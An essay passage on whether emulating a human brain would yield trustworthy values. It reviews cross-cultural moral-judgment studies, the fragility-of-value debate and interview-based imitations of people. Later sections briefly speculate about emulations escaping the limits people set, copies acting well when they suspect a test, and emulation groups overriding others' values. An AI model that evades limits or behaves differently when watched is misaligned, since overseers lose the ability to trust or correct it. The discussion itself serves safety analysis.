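The website also offered three versions of the trolley problem: Switch, Footbridge (pushing someone into the trolley's path) and Loop. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, and the trolley would reach them if it did not hit one person and stop. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. The last column of the table gives 2*p*(1 − *p*), the formula used earlier for philosophers, calculated from the average rates.

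| Case | Would sacrifice one to save five (average of countries) | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 31% |
| Loop | 72% | 40% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 50% |

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice someone in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. Three cases can be ranked in six orders. If each country's order were picked at random, the chance that all 42 would match would be (1/6)⁴¹, or about 1 in 10³². Countries influence one another, so this figure exaggerates how surprising the match is, but the match is clearly not due to chance.

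Yet at the average rates, two randomly chosen people would disagree about Footbridge half the time. So even if the ranking of cases is universal, people can disagree about a single case as much as a yes-or-no question allows.

The rates also varied between countries. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice someone than people in China or Japan were. Awad and colleagues link this to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to act in Switch at 0.67. Earlier research found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and losing a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace. Willingness to sacrifice someone in cases like Footbridge has also risen over the last few decades. Human brain architecture can't have changed in that time, so it does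 not determine the rate.

The participants were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. Awad and colleagues think the universal order probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, object that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because finding a pattern everywhere does not show what causes it.

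Jiang and Harvey's own experiments found the same mix of similarities and differences. English and Chinese participants were both less willing to push someone than to flip a switch. Whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them made no detectable difference in either group. But the Chinese participants were less willing than the English participants to flip the switch, and seemed more influenced by what they thought other people would find acceptable.

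### Pushing by hand

People may dislike the Footbridge sacrifice because it requires physical force, or because it uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two reasons. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries and grouped the countries into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters.

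Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save five. When the person saving the five had to use physical force on the victim, the average rating fell by 0.59 points in the West, 1.10 in the South and 0.85 in the East. It also fell in all three when the story was about a speedboat and drowning swimmers. This is good evidence that people in many cultures share an aversion to harming someone with their own hands.

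In the West, force lowered the ratings more when the death was a means of saving the five than when it was a side effect. The evidence for this pattern was mixed in the South and inconclusive in the East, but that may reflect small samples rather than a cultural difference. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 usable participants in each cluster and got only 690 in the South and 323 in the East for the trolley version.

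The researchers excluded 80.6 percent of participants from the main analysis, often because those people already knew the trolley problem. When the researchers included everyone, force still had an effect in all three clusters, and the more complicated pattern appeared in the East for trolleys but not for speedboats. Most participants were young, educated and online, and none came from small hunter-gatherer societies.

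### A cattle stampede in Nicaragua

Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, posed the trolley problem in a village of about 350 indigenous Mayangna and Miskito farmers. Because trolleys are unfamiliar there, they also told a version in which stampeding cattle are about to kill five men. A bystander can close a gate to send the cattle towards one man, or push a man off a fence into their path.

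In the first study, 94 percent of those asked would close the gate and 62 percent would push the man. In the trolley version, 94 percent would pull the lever and 78 percent would push. These rates were higher than in almost all of the 42 countries. Another team had found that the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice the one man. Research done offline therefore found a wider range of answers than research done online.

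The villagers' ranking was also less clear than the one found online. In the first study they were more reluctant to push than to use the gate or the lever, though the difference in the trolley case could have been due to chance. In a second study, 120 villagers rated the bystander's decision from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Their ratings averaged 3.70 for pulling the lever and 3.64 for pushing the man. Winking and Koster still think the villagers probably have some aversion to pushing, but it is evidently weak.

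Nicaraguan villagers showed no sign of thinking it worse to cause a death by acting than by failing to act. On average, they rated calling a man into the path of a truck at 3.58 and silently letting him walk into it at 3.51. The rural Maya in Chiapas had not drawn this distinction either, although they rated both as bad, while the Nicaraguans rated both as good.

The villagers' comments help explain their answers. One said that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community, and another said that the Mayangna are too few to lose five. The Yali seem to have feared that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If so, the Yali may have been weighing the likely deaths as carefully as a utilitarian would, and their unusual answers don't necessarily reflect different values.

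### What sixty societies approve of

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, instead looked for moral rules that societies share. They proposed that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living together. They used the theory of games in which everyone can gain to predict that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperation. These include helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and respecting what others already possess.

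*Is It Good to Cooperate?* tests the prediction against anthropologists' records of 60 societies. Every moral judgement of these behaviours in the records was favourable. Most of the rules appeared in most of the societies, and the paper reports that they were equally common in every region of the world.

This finding fits the defender's reply well, since a society could in principle have despised loyalty or admired theft from neighbours. But approving of seven things does not settle what to do when they conflict. A judge whose brother has committed a crime must choose between helping a relative and serving the wider group, and two societies that value both may expect opposite choices. Similarly, Ann and Ben agreed that welfare and nature were good, but that did not settle which should come first.

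### Accidents and intentions

Judging accidents less harshly than deliberate wrongs seems as likely as any moral tendency to be universal. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Participants heard about someone who took another person's bag, hit someone, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

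Overall, when an act was intentional, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high. For theft they were 20 times as high, and for the food taboo only 1.5 times. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa, in Fiji.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the Fijian result was about morality. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, he pointed out that the Yasawans gave similarly mild ratings to every act, including poisoning a well. They may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer a researcher. Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation between societies might come from how people interpreted the stories.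 He thought the data were worth publishing anyway, because they showed where to look for an explanation.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes Malagasy villagers who seem to ignore intentions but understand them perfectly well. They believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet when they discuss other wrongs, and even incest, they distinguish people who knew from people who did not.

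This evidence probably means that people everywhere can take intentions into account, and that they partly learn when to do so. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people in every society judge some matters only by what someone did and what happened.

Some shared patterns of moral judgment are less appealing. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. If this tendency is built into the human brain, a brain emulation would have it too.

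### Shared brains, shared culture or shared problems

None of these studies shows that brains cause the patterns. Large societies have exchanged religions, laws and stories for centuries, and everyone who used the Moral Machine had access to the internet. Barrett and colleagues included small-scale societies partly because moral and legal ideas may have spread among larger ones. But even the Nicaraguan village is Catholic, and its languages have borrowed many English words.

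Groups could also develop the same rules because they face the same problems. Bats and insects both have wings because flying is useful, although their wings do not share a design. Similarly, any group whose members own things and need one another's help would probably benefit from rules about possession and returning favours, whatever kind of brain they had. Curry and colleagues' theory allows for this because it includes cultural as well as biological solutions to the problems of cooperation.

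The trolley results are harder to explain this way, because no society needs a rule that ranks Switch above Loop. Still, every society can use a rule against shoving people to their deaths, and people who learned that rule might apply it to Footbridge. The link with relational mobility also suggests that some people reject the sacrifice because they want others to trust them.

Babies provide better evidence of the brain's role, because they have had little time to absorb a culture. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which eight-month-old infants responded to what someone intended and not just to what happened. According to Sperber, earlier experiments by Barrett's group showed that young children in several traditional societies understand that other people can have false beliefs. These abilities are probably built in, and moral judgement uses them, but two adults can have both and still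 disagree about embryo editing.

An emulation would copy what a person had learned as well as the brain's architecture, so for some purposes it wouldn't matter which of the two had kept that person's values within the human range. But copying both might not keep the emulation's values within that range if the range also depended on problems that people share. For example, people have reason to keep promises partly because they need their neighbours. A mind that could copy itself and did not need food or friends would no longer face many of those problems.

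### Fragility of value

Even a narrow range of moral views might be too wide if value is fragile, meaning that slightly wrong values would ruin the future if pursued hard enough. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith sets out Yudkowsky's case for the fragility of value and asks what it implies about people.

Yudkowsky thinks human values have several parts, and that losing one could ruin the future. Without boredom, people might relive the best possible experience forever. Without a desire for contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If nobody valued consciousness, the universe could fill with busy, successful machines that feel nothing.

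Whether one missing part would be so disastrous depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each scored from 0 to 1. A future with nine perfect features and one missing is worth 0.9 if its value is the average of the scores, but 0 if its value is their product. Small errors also matter more in a product, since ten scores of 0.9 average 0.9 but multiply to about 0.35. In Yudkowsky's examples, value works something like a product, but many people would think a universe of repeated bliss was worth something.

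A more general argument relies on what Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. As with Ann's and Ben's scores, the connection between a slightly wrong goal and the right one may hold among familiar options but fail among the far larger number that a very powerful optimizer searches. The option that best serves the wrong goal might then be no better, by the right standard, than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that anyone values.

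Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the connection breaks down. He also cites an objection by Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, who compares leaving boredom out of a mind's values to leaving the nose off a face. A face without a nose looks very wrong, but programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever make that mistake. A mind with slightly wrong values may likewise have small errors throughout rather than a missing part.

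### Are people paperclippers to one another?

In discussions of AI, a paperclipper is a machine that turns everything it can into paperclips. It stands for any powerful mind whose goals are worthless to us. If slight differences in values are enough to make an AI a paperclipper, Carlsmith asks, why don't they make other people paperclippers too?

Some people would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If they still held these views after reflection, the futures they would create should be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standard. If classical utilitarians settled on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and each wanted to fill the universe with their own, each might even find the other's universe as worthless as one filled with paperclips.

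The usual explanation of how an AI could go wrong also seems to apply to people. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects the first artificial minds to have a mess of conflicting motives, and their final goals to depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects a mind's false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but does not correct its values in the same way. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy too, and that the world does not correct people's values either.

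Selfishness makes the problem worse. If Bob and Sally are complete egoists, they may have the same kind of desire, yet Bob wants everything for himself and Sally wants everything for herself. Perhaps people become more generous once they and their families have plenty, but Carlsmith asks why an AI's desires could not also be satisfied at some point.

People have similar bodies, genes, brain architecture and ways of learning a culture, and AI systems do not share all of these. Carlsmith argues that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to make people's values converge if they reflected on them. He calls the idea that they would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

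Taken to its limit, the argument would lead someone not to trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values might shift slightly after watching a documentary. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclipper because they would not kill everyone and would make the future a pleasant place to live. He also doubts that people should judge one another by what they would do with total control of the universe, since much of the danger comes from imagining that anyone has such control.

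If he is right about people, this also counts against the general argument for fragility. That argument sets no limit on how small a disastrous difference can be, so it should apply to differences between humans. If it fails for humans, someone would have to explain why it still works for a particular AI.

### Kindness and lower standards

Several commenters on the essay thought humans were safer than its argument suggests because people care about one another. One wrote that most people want others to get what they want, for its own sake, and that only about 1 percent deal with others purely for personal gain. Another suggested that this links people's values. If part of what Ann wants is for Ben to have what he wants, the harder she pursues her goals, the more she will look after his.

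How much Ann must care about Ben's wishes depends on how strongly their other wishes conflict. In the worst case calculated earlier, their scores had a correlation of −0.5. Suppose Ann gives a share *k* of her concern to Ben's score and the rest to her own. The covariance between her new score and his is then −0.5(1 − *k*) + *k*, which is zero when *k* is one third. If *k* is smaller, her favourite acts still tend to hurt him. If she gives his wishes the same weight as her own, an act four standard deviations above the mean on her new score is expected to be two above the mean for him, instead of two below.

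A third of one's concern is a lot to give a stranger. One commenter objected that people are mostly selfish outside their families, and that bakers sell bread to earn a living. The commenter who had stressed kindness answered that trade depends on most people not cheating even when they could get away with it. Both may be right about ordinary life, where a baker who cares only a little about strangers has good reasons to treat them well, but those reasons would matter less to someone with enough power to ignore everyone else.

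Other commenters thought the standard was too strict. If all people wanted plenty of good food for themselves and did not care if others starved, they would all be paperclippers to one another by the strict standard. Yet they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone. On this view, it is enough for the future to include each person's values, even if those values do not control it. This reply works well when there is enough for everyone, as there might be with food. It works less well for embryo editing or the rights of digital minds, since people who object to a practice usually want nobody to do it.

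Another commenter observed that if everyone with different values were as bad as a paperclipper, every birth would be bad news for everyone already alive. In fact, more people usually means more trade and inventions. But a newborn has no prospect of controlling the universe, so the argument shows only that differences in values are tolerable when power is widely shared.

A shared brain may well rule out a future of paperclips without ruling out much else that people fear. Carlsmith mentions Stalin as someone who presumably should not steer the future, and Stalin had a human brain. A paperclipper would kill people out of indifference, but some human values are worse than indifference, because humans can hate people and want them to suffer.

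## What it means for emulating one person

Since human values range from kindness to cruelty, the safety of an emulation depends largely on whose brain it copies. An accurate emulation would have that person's tuning and learned content as well as the brain architecture everyone shares. An emulation of Marta, the nurse who would edit genes to prevent a fatal disease but not to add height, should therefore extend her values to new cases as she would. Her colleague Tomas, who opposes the editing, would disagree with the emulation as much as he disagrees with her.

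### Three pairs of emulations

Suppose two copies of one mind have spent a year apart, and their owner wants to merge them into a single mind that keeps half of each copy's memories. Nobody alive grew up with the question of whether this is wrong. Three pairs of emulations consider it, with as much time and information as they want.

The emulations of Marta and Ben, two strangers, share a brain architecture and the few things that nearly everyone learns. If the emulations disagree, the cause could be a difference in their tuning, in what else they have learned, or in the order in which they heard the arguments.

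Marta also has an identical twin, Eva, who became an accountant and never nursed a dying child. The twins' emulations share nearly all of their tuning as well, with small differences that arose by chance as their brains grew. If they disagree, the most likely causes are what each has learned and how her reflection happened to go. Real identical twins often differ over authority and equality, so it would not be surprising if these two differed over merging.

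For the last pair, the team runs one scan of Marta twice. On the first morning, the copies are identical. If the software contains no randomness and both copies receive the same input, they will always give the same answers. But suppose one copy spends five years counselling parents at a fertility clinic, while the other works for a company that starts twenty copies of her every morning and deletes nineteen every night. The first might think merging is harmless because each copy partly lives on, while the second might have come to see every copy as someone who can die.

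| Pair | What they share at the start | What could still make them disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Marta and Ben | Architecture | Tuning, learned content, later experience, chance |
| Marta and Eva | Architecture, nearly all tuning | Learned content, later experience, chance |
| Two copies of Marta | Architecture, tuning, learned content | Later experience, chance |

A defender of the shared-brain view could attribute the strangers' disagreement to tuning, and could say that reflection will eventually undo what the twins learned from their different lives. The copies are harder to explain because they begin with the same values and the same way of reasoning. If they still disagreed after long reflection, and neither had made a mistake, even a perfect scan of a trustworthy person would not determine which values her emulation ended up with.

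Nobody can run this experiment yet. The closest thing to two copies of Marta is Marta herself in two different weeks.

### How often people change their own answers

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated them all again about a week later.

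Nearly half of the ratings changed, by about two points on average. About half of these changes only made a participant more or less sure, but 14 percent of all the ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The average crossing covered 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts near the middle. Still, 46 percent of participants did not switch sides on any dilemma.

Participants seem to have had no reason they could name for much of the change in their answers. When 241 of them answered a third time, those who had switched sides on a dilemma were much more likely than others to switch again, though an answer changed for a good reason should have lasted. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that only 16 percent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not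 switch more often.

People make moral choices more consistently when the case is easy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, but 86 to 88 percent of the time when the pair divided people. New cases are probably more like the divisive pairs, so people may be least consistent in the cases where an emulation's values matter most.

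On one of these pairs, answers split 53 to 47, so two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. On average, participants made their usual choice 86.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. If *p* is how often someone makes their usual choice, two of their answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over people who vary this much, that is about 19 percent. A person's earlier answer is therefore a much better guide to their next one than a stranger's answer is, but even a perfect emulation would differ from its original on roughly one such question in five.

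*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, found that people changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time. The researchers analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, and fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Some people came to rely more heavily on the one or two facts about the patients that they considered most important. They might have been forming a clearer view, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

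Choices alone can't show which changes reflect better judgement. Interviews give a few examples of changes that look like real thought. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes two people who, when an interviewer asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. But a person's answer can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies that people could reverse which of two acts they judged more moral when asked in a different way.

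Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, their later one, or neither. An emulation avoids part of this problem because it would copy whatever makes Marta waver, not just one of her answers. But anyone who wants to act on "Marta's values" would still need to decide which of her answers counts. These studies lasted only days or weeks, and people may change more over the decades an emulation could run.

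### Predicting a person from an interview

Researchers can already imitate particular people without using data from their brains. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer 177 survey questions as that person would.

The model gave the same answer as the person 68.85 percent of the time. The participants themselves, asked again two weeks later, repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

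68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

This is a fair way to score an imitation, because a person's own inconsistency limits how closely any model can match her. But a score of 0.85 does not mean that the model got 85 percent of the answers right, and scores can exceed 1. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. A model that always gives her usual answer will match her 90 percent of the time and score 0.90/0.82, or 1.10.

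Much of the 0.85 also requires little information about the individual. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a much more capable model and slightly different questions. Using the interviews alone, the model matched 69.4 percent of answers, hardly better than before. Also giving it each person's answers to other survey questions helped more. With both sources, it matched 73 percent of answers in a comparison of 200 people, while the people matched 80 percent of their own. This suggests the main limit was how much information the model had about each person.

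The imitations did worse at predicting what people did in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the models that worked from a description or a transcript predicted a person's choices better than guessing the average choice for everybody. This is a serious gap for someone choosing whom to trust with power, because how Marta treats a stranger when she has something to lose matters more than what she says in a survey.

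*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the 85 percent figure the strongest evidence of its kind, but points out that it measures only a narrow part of being like someone. Nobody who knew the participants well tried to tell them apart from their imitations, and nobody followed the imitations for months or years.

### Why copying answers is weaker than copying a brain

The survey questions were also mostly about familiar matters. Ann and Ben agreed on nearly everything until welfare and respect for nature favored different answers. An imitation could match nearly all of Marta's answers to familiar questions while using a different rule from hers, just as bracket-sorting networks with different rules agreed on familiar strings.

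The model also usually had to guess. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. For the rest, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to say. A question about merging two copies of a mind would nearly always fall into this group, so the answer would come largely from the model's general picture of people, even if it were in Marta's voice.

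An emulation should do better because, as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, it reproduces the causes of a person's answers. If Marta would recoil from merging because of something she once saw on a ward, the copy should have both the memory and the recoil, even if she never told anyone about them.

But real emulations might fall between the two. If a team doesn't know how some part of the brain works, it can fill the gap with a program trained to behave similarly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that each patch gives us less reason to trust the result. The finished mind might resemble the person for 30 seconds, then slowly drift away as it learned in ways no human does. The patches would have the same weakness as an imitation, since the team could test them only on cases it had data for.

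Testing the whole emulation would also be difficult. The score used by Park and colleagues requires a person who can answer everything twice. Scanning Marta's brain with current methods would kill her, so the team would have to collect all her answers beforehand. If they later thought of a new question, they could not compare the copy's answer with hers.

### What would change after the scan

Even if the scan is perfect on the first day, Marta's emulation must keep learning, and the rules by which brain cells change over hours and days are among the least understood aspects of the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or handle emotion. Slightly wrong rules might act like a drug that Marta could never stop taking. She would still be recognisable, but her temper and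 judgement could change. A team could avoid this by freezing her connections, but then she could not form new memories or learn from an argument.

Speed would change her life less than people often imagine. The same essay estimates that an emulation would need about 20,000 of the AI chips in use around 2025, cost $40,000 an hour and run at most five times as fast as a brain. At top speed, ten years of reflection would take two years and cost about $700 million. Better chips would lower the cost, but an emulation that could do centuries of thinking overnight seems a long way off.

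Even a fivefold speed-up would isolate her. An hour's conversation with an ordinary person would feel to her like five hours, most of it spent waiting. She would find it easier to talk to her own copies, but they would share her blind spots and would probably find her arguments unusually convincing. Marta the nurse, by contrast, had colleagues like Tomas who disagreed with her at lunch.

Copying could change the values of a whole group even if no copy changed her mind. Suppose a tenth of Marta's copies are willing to have their employer delete them after each job. In each round, the employer makes two new copies of every willing one and one of every unwilling one. The ratio of willing to unwilling doubles each round, from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9 after five rounds, when 78 percent are willing. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), argued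 that pressures like this could produce groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might cooperate very well, which would help with some global problems but could also help them override everyone else's values.

Marta might also edit herself. She could turn down her fear before a difficult task, find that she worked better without it, and never turn it back up. Each change might seem reasonable to the version of her that made it. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. The danger is that it would lose those motives in the process. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that the effects of such changes would be harder to interpret in an emulated brain than in an AI whose design people control.

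Other people could edit her too. Someone who broke into her computer could steal a copy of her, remove its scruples and put it to work. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing emulation openly would probably make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure. They tentatively favoured openness. AI agents have since broken into several companies' systems, which makes the pessimistic case harder to dismiss.

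Finally, she might gain power, which would test her character as well as her moral views in a new situation. A nurse answers to doctors, patients and the law, and she needs her salary, so decades of good conduct on a ward don't show how she would behave if nobody could stop her.

These possibilities help explain why Salamon called emulation an unstable resting point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. Salamon still said that emulation might help people build safe AI.

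### Whom to emulate, and how many

The simplest precaution is to choose the person carefully. A team could look for someone honest and kind who has handled responsibility well, and test copies in simulated emergencies before trusting them. But a good record comes almost entirely from familiar situations, and a copy who suspected a test might behave unusually well. Finding good volunteers could also be hard, since few decent people with families will agree to a procedure that kills them. In the Helsinki studies, people who were more willing to manipulate others approved more of uploading. Employers might also choose people for reasons other than decency. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expected competition to fill the world with copies of a few highly productive people.

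A team could instead emulate many different people, so that less depends on any one of them. Disagreement between people makes a single emulation hard to trust, but it helps when several emulations check each other. Suppose three emulations must all approve an action, and each person has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would make them approve a terrible action. If the emulations are copies of one person, the chance that all three have the flaw is still 5 percent, but if they are different people whose flaws are independent, it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Real people's flaws are not fully independent, because people share a brain architecture and much of their culture. If most people care too little about distant strangers, adding more people won't correct that bias.

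The main objection to emulating many people is the computing power it would take. By the estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, one percent of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run about 50 emulations. If 2 percent of humanity holds a certain view, the chance that none of 50 randomly chosen people holds it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. All 50 would also have to die to be scanned, at least with present methods.

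A varied group would still need some way to make decisions. It could vote, but if there is no truth about how much wild rivers matter, outvoting Ann or Ben doesn't bring either of them closer to it. Voting also fails when voters can copy themselves. If each copy has a vote, whoever can make the most copies wins, and if each original person has one vote, the two copies of Marta must share it even though they disagree about merging.

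Bargaining takes account of how much people care about each issue. Ben might accept a dam in one valley if Ann agrees to leave another valley alone, and both could prefer this to a coin toss. But a bargain reflects the bargainers' power as well as their values. Someone can get more by making a credible threat, and anyone without a representative gets only what the others choose to give. A committee of emulations could reach a deal that suited all its members but was terrible for everyone still living in a body.

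The remaining option is to limit what any one emulation can do. Carlsmith treats the problem as partly one of the balance of power, because much of the danger he describes comes from one mind controlling everything. People have never had identical values, but they can live together partly because laws, rivals and the need for one another's help usually keep any one person from becoming a dictator.

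Carlsmith warns that this can give false comfort. If power were divided between machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks, there would be no dictator, but humans might still die out. A balance among the powerful won't protect humans if everyone with power is indifferent to them and they have nothing to trade. Those who do care about people need enough power to defend them, though not total control. So with limits on power, an emulation's values don't have to match other people's as closely, but they still matter.

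The main objection to limits is that they conflict with one of the greatest hopes for emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes a scenario in which an emulated human increases her own intelligence and then somehow stops other AI from killing everyone. Anyone who could do that could probably escape the limits people had set. Limits would also be hard to enforce on copies. A thousand Martas in separate jobs could act as one person if they trusted one another completely, so separating their jobs might not create a balance of power.

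### When one decent person is good enough

An emulation with modest powers doesn't need values that everyone would endorse on reflection. Suppose Marta's emulation checks whether an AI system is giving patients honest medical advice. Her views on embryo editing hardly matter for this job. Tomas could trust the emulation to do it, just as he trusts the living Marta with his patients even though they disagree about embryo editing.

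Differences in values do less harm in such a task for several reasons. The cases are mostly like ones she has met, so people with somewhat different values would usually reach the same answer. Even two people who would build very different utopias can usually agree that a doctor shouldn't lie about a drug's side effects. Other people can also check her work, reverse a bad decision and replace her. Finally, she chooses among a few ordinary options instead of searching for the best possible arrangement of the world, and the argument for the fragility of value depends on that kind of search.

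Copying could also make her answers steadier. Suppose she makes her usual choice in a difficult case 86 percent of the time. If five copies consider it separately, and their lapses are independent, the majority will make her usual choice about 98 percent of the time. The copies would need to have had somewhat different days, because identical minds in identical moods would have the same lapse. Taking the majority choice would reduce the effect of these lapses but would not correct her settled prejudices.

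A practical objection is that a hospital could simply hire a nurse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Ordinary AI would be cheaper still, and the essay argues that an emulation is unlikely to be more trustworthy, since developers can inspect and test AI systems far more thoroughly. One decent person's values may well be good enough for limited work, but most limited work doesn't require an emulation. Emulation is best suited to jobs that need one particular person's judgement in many places at once, or after that person has died.

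A limited task can also broaden without anyone changing the job description. Marta's emulation might spend years advising a hospital on which patients should get kidneys, giving their dependent children the weight most people would. Then a patient arrives whose only dependent is an emulation of his late wife, which he pays to keep running. Marta's emulation would probably have an opinion, possibly a humane one, but Tomas would be right to want a say before the hospital acted on it.
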